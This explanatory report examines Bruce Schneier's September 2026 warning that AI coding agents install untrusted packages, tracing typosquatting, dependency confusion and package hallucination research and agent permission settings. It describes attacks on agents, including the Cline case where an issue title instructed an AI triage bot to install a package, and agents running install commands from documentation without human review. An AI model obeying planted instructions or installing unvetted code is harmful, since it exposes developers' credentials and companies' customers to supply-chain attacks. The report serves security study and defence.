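# Bruce Schneier's September 2026 warning about AI coding agents installing untrusted code

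## What Schneier wrote and the background it assumes

On 4 September 2026 the American security technologist Bruce Schneier warned on his blog that AI coding agents were installing software of unknown origin inside companies. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files and web pages, writes code and runs commands to finish a programming task. Much of the software it installs comes from public download services where anyone can publish. Researchers had just reported that agents at large companies and startups would download and run software the researchers had placed on these services under names that corporate documentation mentioned but nobody owned. Schneier expected attackers to use the same method to do harm.

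### The post

Schneier's post, *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), contains only three sentences of his own. It opens with the first, "We cannot forget that AI coding agents are not yet trustworthy", and then reproduces a passage from the technology news site Ars Technica. Schneier then writes "This kind of thing will be exploited" and tells readers to think of "Solar Winds–style supply chain attacks", a reference to the 2020 intrusion in which attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software. The post ends with a quotation from Alon Hertz, one of the researchers.

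All the evidence is in the Ars Technica passage, which describes work by researchers at an Israeli startup. They searched corporate websites for files written for language models and found some that pointed to unregistered names. They then registered a handful of those names and recorded which machines ran the code they put there. Schneier took no part in that work and adds no data to it. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, which also credits Ars Technica, had reported the story at the end of August.

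"The trust model is broken," Hertz wrote, because agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them", and the people supervising the agents don't either. He added that existing safeguards do not cover the growing number of places where this can happen. Hertz is interpreting his own experiment, and his company is a "stealth" startup, meaning it has not yet announced its business, so a reader of the post cannot tell whether it plans to sell a remedy.

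Schneier's own contribution is therefore a judgement (agents do not yet deserve trust) and a forecast with no date or estimate of scale. People took notice partly because of who he is. Schneier has written 14 books and teaches public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Toronto's Munk School, according to Vector Institute's *Bruce Schneier*. His blog and his newsletter, Crypto-Gram, have more than 250,000 readers, according to Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier*.

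In the post, Schneier assumes that readers know what a coding agent does, where programmers get their code, and why installing software can be as dangerous as running it.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent runs commands itself, while a chatbot can suggest a command but leaves the user to decide whether to run it. Willison, a programmer who writes widely on language models, defines agents as models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is an operation that the surrounding program makes available to the model, such as opening a file, fetching a web page or running a command in the terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer.

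In each pass through the loop, the model receives the user's request and whatever material the program has gathered so far, then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the operation and adds the result to the text the model will process next. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes this cycle as repeating until the task is complete. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides it into three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Verification matters for security because an agent commonly checks its work by running it.

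Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in the user's terminal and can do anything a person could do from the command line. OpenAI's Codex CLI, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) calls a "local software agent", also changes software on the user's machine. The model may run in a distant data centre, but the commands take effect on the developer's laptop or a company server.

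In this loop, the model receives any documentation page the agent fetches as text, alongside the user's request. If the page contains a line such as `npm install X`, the model may treat it as information about how the product works or as the next thing to do. A human developer would have to copy the line and press Enter, but an agent may run it with no person involved. The journalist Brian Krebs made this point in March 2026 when he wrote that agents were "blurring the lines between data and code" (Krebs on Security, 2026).

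### Packages, registries and dependencies

For routine work, such as reading a file format or connecting to a payment service, most programmers use packages, which are bundles of reusable code that a program can download. npm's *About packages and modules* defines a JavaScript package more strictly, as a file or directory described by a `package.json` file. That file contains the package's name and version and can list other packages it needs.

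Packages are stored in registries, public services from which anyone can download them by name. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, which GitHub has owned since 2020, and the main one for Python is PyPI. The program that downloads JavaScript packages to a developer's machine is also called npm. Its Python counterpart is pip. An install command, such as `pip install X` or `npm install X`, runs one of these programs to download a package.

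Such a line identifies the package almost entirely by name. Unless a company has configured its own registry, npm looks the name up in the public one, as npm's *registry* page explains. If the command specifies no version, npm normally installs the one the publisher has tagged "latest". If nobody has registered the name, the command fails. Once somebody registers it, running the same command from the same documentation page installs that person's code. An unclaimed name is one that is mentioned somewhere but that anyone can still register.

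Installing one package usually brings in others. The command fetches the named package "and any packages that it depends on", according to the npm documentation, and those packages may have dependencies of their own. Projects often keep a lockfile, a record of the exact versions in use, so that later installs reproduce the same set. A lockfile helps only with packages that a team has already chosen, so an agent can't use it to judge a package name it has just found on a web page.

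Each of these packages is in effect a supplier, and most developers have never looked at most of theirs. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. One such attack, in early 2026, went through the coding assistant Cline. Its makers had set up a Claude session to sort incoming problem reports, and any user of the code-hosting site GitHub could trigger it by filing one. On 28 January, according to an analysis by the security firm grith.ai that Krebs on Security quotes, an attacker filed a report whose title resembled a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several more flaws to get a malicious package into Cline's nightly release, which went out as an official update. The update installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, with full system access on thousands of machines whose users had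 not asked for it.

### Why installing can mean executing

Package installers have long combined downloading code with running it, which most people think of as separate acts. *Secure installs*, a page in the official documentation for Python's installer, pip, states that by default an install "involves running arbitrary code from distributions".

In JavaScript the usual mechanism is the install script. A package's author can list commands under the labels `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, and npm passes them to the operating system's command interpreter. npm's *scripts* page notes that these commands can run any executable file, not just JavaScript. Install scripts have legitimate uses. Some packages contain parts that must be compiled for the user's machine, and ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 and install scripts (allowScripts)* points out that popular packages such as sharp need install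 scripts to work at all. But for years npm automatically ran the scripts of every package in the dependency tree, including packages the developer had never heard of.

npm stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default shortly before the experiment became public. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced on 7 July that npm 12 was available with this change and would run only the scripts a project explicitly allows. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a developer reviews the pending scripts and approves the trusted ones, and npm writes the approvals into `package.json`. npm 12 also stopped fetching dependencies from web addresses and Git repositories by default. Older versions still run the scripts and fetch these dependencies by default. Blocking an install script only delays a package's code, which still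 runs when a program loads the package.

Python offers more openings. Its packages come in two forms. A wheel is a ready-built archive that pip only unpacks. A source distribution contains build instructions, and installing it means running them, often through a file named `setup.py`. Cisco Talos' *The serpent's tongue luring the python out of its den* warns that this file can run even during a download. A speaker at the PyTexas 2026 conference found that 454 of the top 1,000 PyPI packages still ship a `setup.py`, a figure repeated in Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*.

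Wheels are safer during installation but not much safer afterwards. Loading a package runs its `__init__.py` file. A wheel can also install a `.pth` file, and Python executes certain lines in such files every time it starts, even if nobody uses the package. Attackers used both routes in 2026. In March, a malicious release of litellm included a `.pth` file that sent cloud credentials to an attacker's server whenever the victim ran any Python command. In April, two malicious releases of lightning, a machine-learning package, started their payload in the background as soon as a program loaded them. Neither attack, both of which the Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes, depended on running code during installation.

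Some commands install a package and run it in one step. `npx X`, which comes with npm, fetches the package X if it is not already present and immediately runs the command it contains. The package's author determines what that command does. By default, npx asks for confirmation before downloading anything, to guard against mistyped names. But according to npm's documentation, it proceeds without asking when no interactive terminal is attached or when it detects an automated build system. An agent that launches commands from within another program can easily meet the first condition. The new block on install scripts doesn't help here, because the purpose of npx is to run the package's command.

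### What the code can reach

An operating system limits what a program can access largely according to the account that started it. When an agent starts npm and npm starts a script, all three normally run under the same account. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* says that install scripts run "with the full privileges of whoever ran npm install". Semgrep sells security tools, but the pip and npm documentation gives no reason to doubt this description.

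On a developer's laptop, those privileges usually cover source code, saved passwords and the SSH keys used to log in to other machines, and they may also cover cloud credentials. If the laptop is connected to the company network, code running on it can try to contact internal systems that outsiders cannot see. A build machine, the server that automatically tests and releases a company's software, holds other sensitive data, such as the deployment tokens Semgrep mentions, which authorise a release. Someone who steals one may be able to ship altered software to the company's customers, which would closely resemble the SolarWinds attack.

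A company can limit its agents' access by giving them a restricted account of their own or confining them to an isolated virtual machine with limited network access. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* advises security teams to check which arrangement they have, since an agent may inherit a developer's full credentials. It is hard to say how many companies restrict their agents in these ways. James Wilson of the security news show Risky Business told Krebs that far too many users of OpenClaw start it on a personal device with no isolation, but he was talking about enthusiasts, and corporate practice may well be stricter.

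### One install command from decision to running code

The sax package, a harmless example from npm's documentation, reads the data format XML. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program accept XML files.

1. The agent reads the project's files and finds nothing that handles XML. The model's next output is a request to run `npm install sax`.
2. The agent's software passes the line to the command interpreter, after asking the developer for approval if the settings require it. The interpreter starts npm under the developer's account.
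3. npm looks up "sax" in the public registry, picks the version tagged "latest", downloads it along with any dependencies and unpacks everything into the project's `node_modules` folder. It also adds sax to the project's list of dependencies.
4. If any of the downloaded packages has an install script, npm 11 runs it now. npm 12 skips it with a warning, unless the project has approved it.
5. npm's success message goes back to the model as text. The model writes code that loads sax, then runs the program to see whether it works. At this moment the package's code executes with the developer's access, under either version of npm.

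No step in the sequence requires anyone to check who publishes sax. The developer asked for XML support and may never have seen the package's name. The agent's test run in step 5 is enough to execute the package's code.

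## Attacks through unclaimed package names, 2016 to 2025

A registry serves whatever somebody has published under a name, so an outsider who can predict which unclaimed names people will type can run code on their machines. Researchers have demonstrated this since 2016, first with misspelled names and later with the names of companies' private packages. Since 2023 they have also done it with the names of nonexistent packages that language models sometimes recommend.

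### Misspelled names

Typosquatting originally meant registering a web domain one typing error away from a popular one. In late 2015 and early 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, a student writing his bachelor's thesis, tried it with packages, uploading 214 of them to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, under names people were likely to type by mistake. During installation, each package ran a small program that reported the machine's operating system, the user's level of access and some other details to a university server, then printed a warning that the user might have made a typo.

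The program ran on 17,289 machines, counted by IP address. PyPI accounted for 15,221 of them, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. At least 43.6% of the machines ran it with administrator rights. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) credits Tschacher with 45,334 installations in two weeks, but that is the number of requests his server received over the whole experiment, which lasted months. Many of the requests were duplicates, because pip ran each package's setup file twice.

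His most popular packages were hardly misspellings. People had probably seen the names in working code and assumed that PyPI used the same ones. `urllib2`, which 3,929 machines installed in just under two weeks, is the name of a module that came with Python, so nobody had needed to register it on PyPI. `bs4` drew the most installs per day, 366 on average. Programs use that name to load Beautiful Soup, a tool for reading web pages, but its PyPI name is `beautifulsoup4`. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) points out that a wrong name can come from a copied tutorial as easily as from a typing mistake.

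The packages averaged 92 installs each, with a standard deviation of 433, so a few names accounted for most of the installs. Tschacher also found a way to discover more names to register. His program collected past pip commands where it could, and of the 1,454 machines that sent some, 90 had tried to install `git` and 89 `scikit`. An attacker could register those names, collect more command histories from the new victims and repeat the process. Tschacher suggested that registries search their own logs for nonexistent packages that users often request, and block those names.

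Schneier wrote a two-sentence post about the thesis on his blog, Schneier on Security, in 2016, long before he wrote about coding agents. The post was titled *Infecting Systems by Typosquatting Programming Language Libraries*. Developers still make the same mistakes. Bagmar and Saraf found that `sklearn`, a placeholder on PyPI, still gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from people who want `scikit-learn`, which programs import as `sklearn`.

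### Private names on public registries

Many companies write packages for internal use and keep them in a private registry. Their projects usually need public packages too, so the installer has to look in both places. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan reported the results of publishing packages on public registries under companies' internal package names, an attack he called dependency confusion. The attack doesn't require a typing error, because the company's own build instructions request the name.

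An outsider can get a package installed in place of a company's own by giving it the same name and a higher version number. Suppose a company keeps a package called `acme-invoices` at version 1.4.0 in its own registry, and its projects accept newer versions. An outsider then publishes `acme-invoices` version 99.0.0 on PyPI. If the company runs pip with the option `--extra-index-url`, pip checks both the company's registry and PyPI and installs the higher version. Simon Willison warned Python developers about this on his weblog in 2021. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes the same problem for the programming language PHP.

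Birsan's code ran inside 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Yelp and Tesla, according to CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*. AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack* reported that it reached several machines on Apple's internal network. Birsan told the companies what he had found, and they paid him more than $130,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. Single payments reached $40,000, according to Laptop Mag's *Someone hacked into Apple, Microsoft and PayPal*. Birsan had help, which he acknowledged at the end of his own report, according to Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021).

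These companies were among the best defended in the world, but no single patch could protect them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that keeps a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, traces the problem to how users configured their installers. A company could replace `--extra-index-url` with `--index-url`, which makes pip consult one registry instead of two. But CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* notes that organisations had to fix one repository or one build at a time. The old option remains common. In June 2026 Bagmar and Saraf found it in more than 5,500 README files, which introduce software projects, and in 6,900 files listing Python dependencies. These are rough counts from GitHub's search and include copies of the same project. Many of the uses are harmless, since the option is dangerous only if an outsider can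 claim a name that the second registry supplies.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which the project supplied itself. An attacker published a package with the same name on PyPI that stole SSH keys and environment variables, the settings where developers often keep passwords.

Dependency confusion lets an attacker choose the victim, unlike typosquatting, which catches anyone who mistypes a popular package's name. Only one company's machines are likely to request an internal package such as `acme-invoices`. The attacker has to learn that name first, and a leaked file can reveal it.

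### Names whose owners have gone

Some names become available after years of normal use. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can register it. The new owner controls every download address on the domain and receives the email sent there, which may include the message that resets a package maintainer's password. An account name on a code-hosting site can also become available if its owner deletes or renames the account. Old install instructions still point to the same domain or account name, so the new owner does not have to guess what people will type.

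The programming language Go has no central package registry. As the security researcher Bar Lanyado explains in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Go packages sit in many separate places, such as private domains and GitHub repositories. A Go package's name is also its address, so whoever controls the domain or account controls the package. This can also protect users. When Lanyado asked language models for Go packages, many of those they made up had addresses under domains or accounts that already belonged to someone, so an attacker could not have published anything there.

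### Names that language models make up

Lanyado was studying package hallucination, in which a language model names a package that does not exist. His first test, at the security company Vulcan Cyber, put 457 programming questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo. For almost 30% of them, the model recommended at least one package that nobody had published. In March 2024, after moving to another security company, Lasso Security, he published a larger test with 47,803 "how to" questions and four models. He reported hallucination rates of 22.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 24.2% for GPT-4, 29.1% for Cohere's Coral and 64.5% for Google's Gemini Pro.

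One name that came up was `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has a command-line tool of that name, but it comes in the `huggingface_hub` package. Nobody had registered `huggingface-cli` on PyPI, so Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. He also uploaded one called `blabladsa123`, which no person would request, to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. By his count, `huggingface-cli` received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article about the test, reports more than 15,000 over roughly the same period and says it is unclear whether AI-generated code caused them.

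That doubt is reasonable. The control package accounts for downloads by scanners, but a developer who knew the real tool could easily have guessed `pip install huggingface-cli` without asking a model, just as people had guessed `bs4`. A build server that installs the package every night also adds a download each night. The test shows plenty of demand for the name, but not how much of it came from language models.

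Lanyado also searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. The README of a research project from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, included instructions to install it. A mistaken name in a README reaches everyone who follows the instructions, whether or not they use AI. Names in llms.txt files, which website owners publish for language models, later reached coding agents in much the same way. The invented name `react-codeshift` did too. Aikido, a security company, found it in a set of AI-written instructions for agents in January 2026.

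Registering package names that models tend to invent is now called slopsquatting. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, Park credits Seth Larson with coining the word.

### How often it happens

The most extensive early measurement came from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, which the USENIX Security conference published in 2025. They tested three commercial GPT models from OpenAI and 13 open-source models. Half of their prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The other half were programming tasks that a language model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models wrote Python code and 14 also wrote JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total.

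The packages a piece of code needs can be hard to identify, because the name in the code may differ from the name in the registry. The researchers collected names in three ways. They searched the output for install commands, which appeared in 7% of it. They gave each sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages it required. They also asked the model which packages it would use for the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

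The models' output contained 2.23 million package mentions, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were of packages that did not exist. Many of these were repeats, leaving 205,474 distinct invented names. The 19.7% is a share of package mentions, not of code samples. The university's own announcement mistakenly refers to "440,445 of 2.23 million code samples" (UTSA, 2025), but 2.23 million is almost four times the number of samples the researchers generated.

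The overall figure is also a poor guide to any particular model, because 13 of the 16 were open-source, and 21.7% of the packages those models named did not exist, compared with 5.2% for the commercial models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the best open-source model, a small version of DeepSeek, had 13.63%. Rates were higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%), and questions about recent topics produced more nonexistent packages than questions about older topics.

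GPT-4's rate in this study was 4.05%, about a sixth of what Lanyado had reported. One likely reason is that Lanyado appears to have measured the share of questions that drew an invented package, while Spracklen and colleagues measured the share of recommended packages that were invented. If an answer recommends four real packages and one invented one, Lanyado's method counts the whole answer as a failure, while the other method gives it a rate of 20%.

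The older Python figures may still be a little too high. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports that modules such as `os` and `json` come with Python and so are not listed in any registry. A test that checks only the registry counts them as invented, which raised the Python rate in the paper's own data by up to 9.4 percentage points. The size of the error must depend on how a study collects its names, and nobody has recalculated the 2024 figures to correct for it.

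### Why repetition matters

An attacker has to register an invented name before the victim's model produces it, which would be close to hopeless if models made up a different name every time. To test whether the names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented packages, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% never came back. The 43% is a share of names already known to be invented, not the rate at which models invent packages, and it applies only to Python and the four models in this part of the study.

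By asking a model the same common question a few times, an attacker can tell which package names it invents reliably and which are one-off errors. The attacker can then register the reliable names and expect other people who ask the same question to get the same answer. The attacker doesn't need to know who those people are or break into anything, and publishing on npm or PyPI is free.

The repetition also suggests that many invented names are the model's most likely answers, rather than unlucky results of the partly random way language models normally choose each word. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted the models to more probable choices, the rate of invention rose slightly. Reducing the overall randomness lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem.

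The researchers also found that 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models, so an attacker would do best to know which model the victims use. Most of the names did not look like typing errors. Nearly half of the invented Python names differed from the closest real package by six or more characters, so a registry searching for near-copies of popular names would miss them. Packages that had disappeared from PyPI, which the researchers had expected models to recommend, accounted for only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names.

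Spracklen and colleagues never registered any of the package names, because they thought doing so would mislead users and undermine the registry. Their study measures how many opportunities an attacker would have, but it doesn't show how many developers would install a package registered under one of those names.

### Newer models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released in 2025 and early 2026, and collected almost 200,000 answers in April 2026. In November he checked the package names in them against the live registries. If somebody had created a package after a model named it, he still counted the name as invented.

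| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

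The best of these models is no better than GPT-4 Turbo was in 2024. The large gap between commercial and open models has closed, at least for DeepSeek, the only open model tested. Every model now does worse in Python, the reverse of the earlier result. GPT-5.4-mini looks worst by one measure and best by the other, partly because it refused or gave no usable code in 31.5% of cases.

The comparison with 2024 is approximate. Churilov extracted package names from install commands and code, whereas Spracklen and colleagues relied heavily on asking the model for them. The prompts had been public since January 2025 and may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make their rates look better than they are. Two of the five newer models are also small, cheap versions of their makers' models. Earlier versions of the paper reported higher rates, up to 6.10%. Churilov withdrew those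 after finding that he had counted some correct code as using invented packages, because the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the package's own name.

All five models invented the same 104 names. If the registry allows it, an attacker who registers one of these names can reach users of models from four companies. Four of the 104 are under an npm prefix that belongs to an organisation, so outsiders cannot register them, and PyPI also blocks some names. Churilov suspects that the models learned the same errors from the same tutorials and documentation, which often refer to a package by an informal name.

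Churilov also measured how often somebody registers an invented name. Of 2,282 such names, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. He did not inspect the other 22, some of which may belong to researchers or defenders, who also register such names. He had accidentally left his list of shared names in a public repository for those six months, so he could test whether publication attracted attackers. About 1% of the published names were registered, about the same rate as the rest, but his sample was too small to reliably detect an increase unless the rate rose to about 10%.

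At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries later removed. Outsiders cannot publish under 13 of them, because npm has replaced those packages with its own placeholders. Churilov calls such names natural targets for a new attack, which is too strong for those 13. The ten on PyPI are a more plausible risk, unless PyPI has blocked the names.

Small models that people run on their own computers remain a weak point. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with between one and eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. When they put made-up package names into some prompts, the share of invented packages in the answers rose by up to 45 percentage points. For Ruby, the share reached between 80.9% and 95.2%. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls this induced hallucination, as opposed to natural hallucination, in which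 the model comes up with the name unprompted. The distinction is useful because a model can make an induced error just by accepting a name that somebody else supplied, as an agent does when it follows a mistaken README.

### Agents that can look a name up

A coding agent can search the web or query a registry before it installs a package, which the models in these tests could not do. Park compared 11 models with three coding tools on web-development tasks. Claude Code and Codex produced roughly half as many invented names as the models alone. Cursor, which he had connected to live search and documentation services, produced the fewest but still made some mistakes. For example, it listed `serverless`, a JavaScript tool, as a Python package.

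The direction of this result is plausible, but the size is doubtful. Park ran the agents by hand on only ten of his 100 tasks, and chose the ten on which the plain models had done worst. The agents would probably show some improvement on those ten even if they were no better than the plain models. Several of the task prompts also included instructions to use libraries that do not exist. One specified "the latest" PyWebSocketX and VulcanMind, and both then appeared among Claude Code's invented packages. The prompts induced these errors, which show that an agent may accept a false name in its instructions even when it can check it.

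Rubino's *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting* tested that behaviour more directly by giving ten models 30 package names already known to be invented. Seven of the models were commercial, and three were small enough to run on a personal computer. Without a registry lookup, the models accepted between 0% and 87% of the fake packages, and one of the small models accepted the most. With a lookup, they accepted between 0% and 3%. Rubino makes the lookup tool used in the test, and 30 names is a small sample.

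This kind of lookup shows only whether a package exists. If nobody has registered the name, the agent can stop. Once an attacker has registered it, an agent that checks nothing else will install the package. Park warns that looking up a package on PyPI can therefore give developers a false sense of security. The low rates in these tests were measured on names that nobody had yet claimed.

Training models not to invent package names presents a related difficulty. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a follow-up by Spracklen and others, describes a method that cuts package hallucination by 88% while maintaining the model's scores on programming tests. According to Churilov, the method uses the registry to teach the model which names are real, and its designers acknowledge that if an attacker registered invented names in advance, it would teach the model that those names are real too. At the rate Churilov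 measured, about one name in a hundred over six months, this would not do much damage yet.

Agents seem to recognise many of the older tricks. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of agent software and model by asking them to set up booby-trapped projects. The agents corrected obvious misspellings such as `tranformers` in nearly every run, but did less well with believable ones such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`. Almost all of them installed packages from untrusted registries when the project's files specified those registries, including through the `--extra-index-url` option that Birsan had exploited.

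Endor Labs' *The State of Dependency Management 2025* (2025) says that 34% of the dependency versions agents chose do not exist. This figure has little to do with unclaimed names. If the package is real and only the version number is wrong, an outsider cannot exploit the error, because only the package's owner can publish a new version.

The risk created by a given rate depends on how often agents add packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents had proposed to software projects and found that only 1.3%, or about 350, added a new dependency. But a proposed change contains only what the agent decided to keep. If an agent installed a package to try something out and then deleted it, the package's code could already have run, and the installation would not appear in the data.

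## Coding agents start running install commands, 2025 to August 2026

In most tests of invented package names, a model only wrote the name, and nothing was installed unless a person typed it into a terminal. Coding agents can run the install command themselves. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of developers said they used AI agents, and a smaller follow-up survey in April 2026 found 59%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures. Agents can still ask for approval before running a command, but many developers have turned these prompts off or answer them without reading them.

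### Where a person used to see the name

Suppose a model's answer or a documentation page contains the line `npx X`, and nobody has checked what X is.

| Stage | With a chat assistant | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The command appears | The user reads it in the answer or on the page | The model writes it, or finds it in a page or file |
| Before it runs | The user copies it into the terminal and presses Enter, and may notice a strange name | The agent's software checks its permission settings and asks the user only if they require it |
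| If nobody owns the name | The user sees an error and may look into it | The model receives the error and may try another name |
| If somebody owns the name | The user sees the package's name and version and has to confirm | The agent can confirm, or `npx` goes ahead without asking |
| Afterwards | The user sees the installer's output | The model receives the output, and the user may see only a summary |

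Human review of install commands was never very good. In July 2025 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, was trying out a database library and ran `npx mikro-orm-esm`, a command from its documentation. He got an error because no package had that name, and only that error led him to wonder what would have happened if somebody had registered it. npx would have shown him the package's name and version number and asked whether to proceed. "I would've just hit y," Eriksen writes in *npx Confusion*, because nothing in that prompt distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool.

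Before pressing Enter, a developer might spot a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address, a protection Bagmar and Saraf call "incidental". Tschacher's packages ran on more than 17,000 machines despite it. An agent removes even this small chance, along with the error message, which was the protection that worked in Eriksen's case.

### What the settings allow

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and terminal command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published in March 2026, calls that default "purposefully conservative" and says that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Users who found the questions tiresome could turn them all off with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

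Users could also approve commands in advance by listing them in a settings file. Claude Code has a tool that searches a user's past sessions for harmless commands that repeatedly triggered approval prompts, and suggests adding them to the list. This suits a command such as `ls`, which lists files and does the same thing every time, but the effect of `npm install` depends on the package. A rule that allows it for any package removes the only prompt that would have shown the user the package's name.

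Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in that March post, leaves the decision to a classifier, an AI system that checks each action and blocks those that look potentially harmful, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface or Amazon's and Google's cloud services, still had to switch it on, according to the vendor blog Hyrax. Many large companies were therefore on the older default when the experiment Schneier cited became public, unless they or their developers had changed it.

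OpenAI's Codex has a similar setting called auto-review. According to the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, auto-review sends a classifier the requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, such as a command that needs more access than Codex's restricted environment allows. Users can also turn off approval requests entirely by starting the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and Codex with options such as `--yolo`, or Cursor's with `--force`.

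Bagmar and Saraf examined these three and Claude Code in July 2026. None had a built-in step to check whether a package existed, where it came from or whether it had known security flaws before installing it. All four relied on the model's judgement or the user's. Auto mode adds a classifier's judgement, but a command that installs a malicious package can look exactly like one that installs a legitimate package, so the classifier has little basis for telling them apart without information about the package itself.

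### How people answer the requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. An earlier figure was 93%. Neither figure shows that users are careless, since most requests probably concern routine commands that deserve approval. Anthropic tested this more directly by comparing people with its classifier on 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers stopped 143 (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Hyrax, which reports these results, adds that the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

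Anthropic had a product to promote, and testers may click faster than people protecting their own files. The decline over a session is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing testers doing the same job at different times. It is also consistent with what developers report about themselves.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved seven types of agent action without looking closely. Of these developers, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type. The share was almost as high, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. A command that an agent runs while working may leave no trace in the finished code they review. Only 20% of all respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did.

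Among respondents who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests without close review. The respondents came from social media and a paid survey service and described their own habits, so the percentages do not apply to developers in general.

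In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture in interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. But some interviewees named package installation among the requests that made them cautious.

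Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Those who wrote their own rules in advance stopped fewer actions that went too far than those who judged each action separately or left the judging to a model. When the rule writers could choose between allowing, forbidding and being asked, most picked "ask" for most of their rules, so they still had to decide on those actions as they came up.

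An approval request can also fail to tell the user anything useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and traced 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a request that did not make its effect clear, with a few reports falling into both groups. One example of an unclear request is to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever the file contains. A request to install a package has the same defect, since it shows the package's name but not its code. The 290 reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

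### Which packages agents choose

Agents do not appear to pick packages more carefully than people do. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It covers 117,062 changes to the dependency lists of popular GitHub projects, all from pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known security flaw in 2.46% of cases (924 of 37,574), compared with 1.64% for humans (659 of 40,110). A repaired version was already available for 87% of the agents' bad choices.

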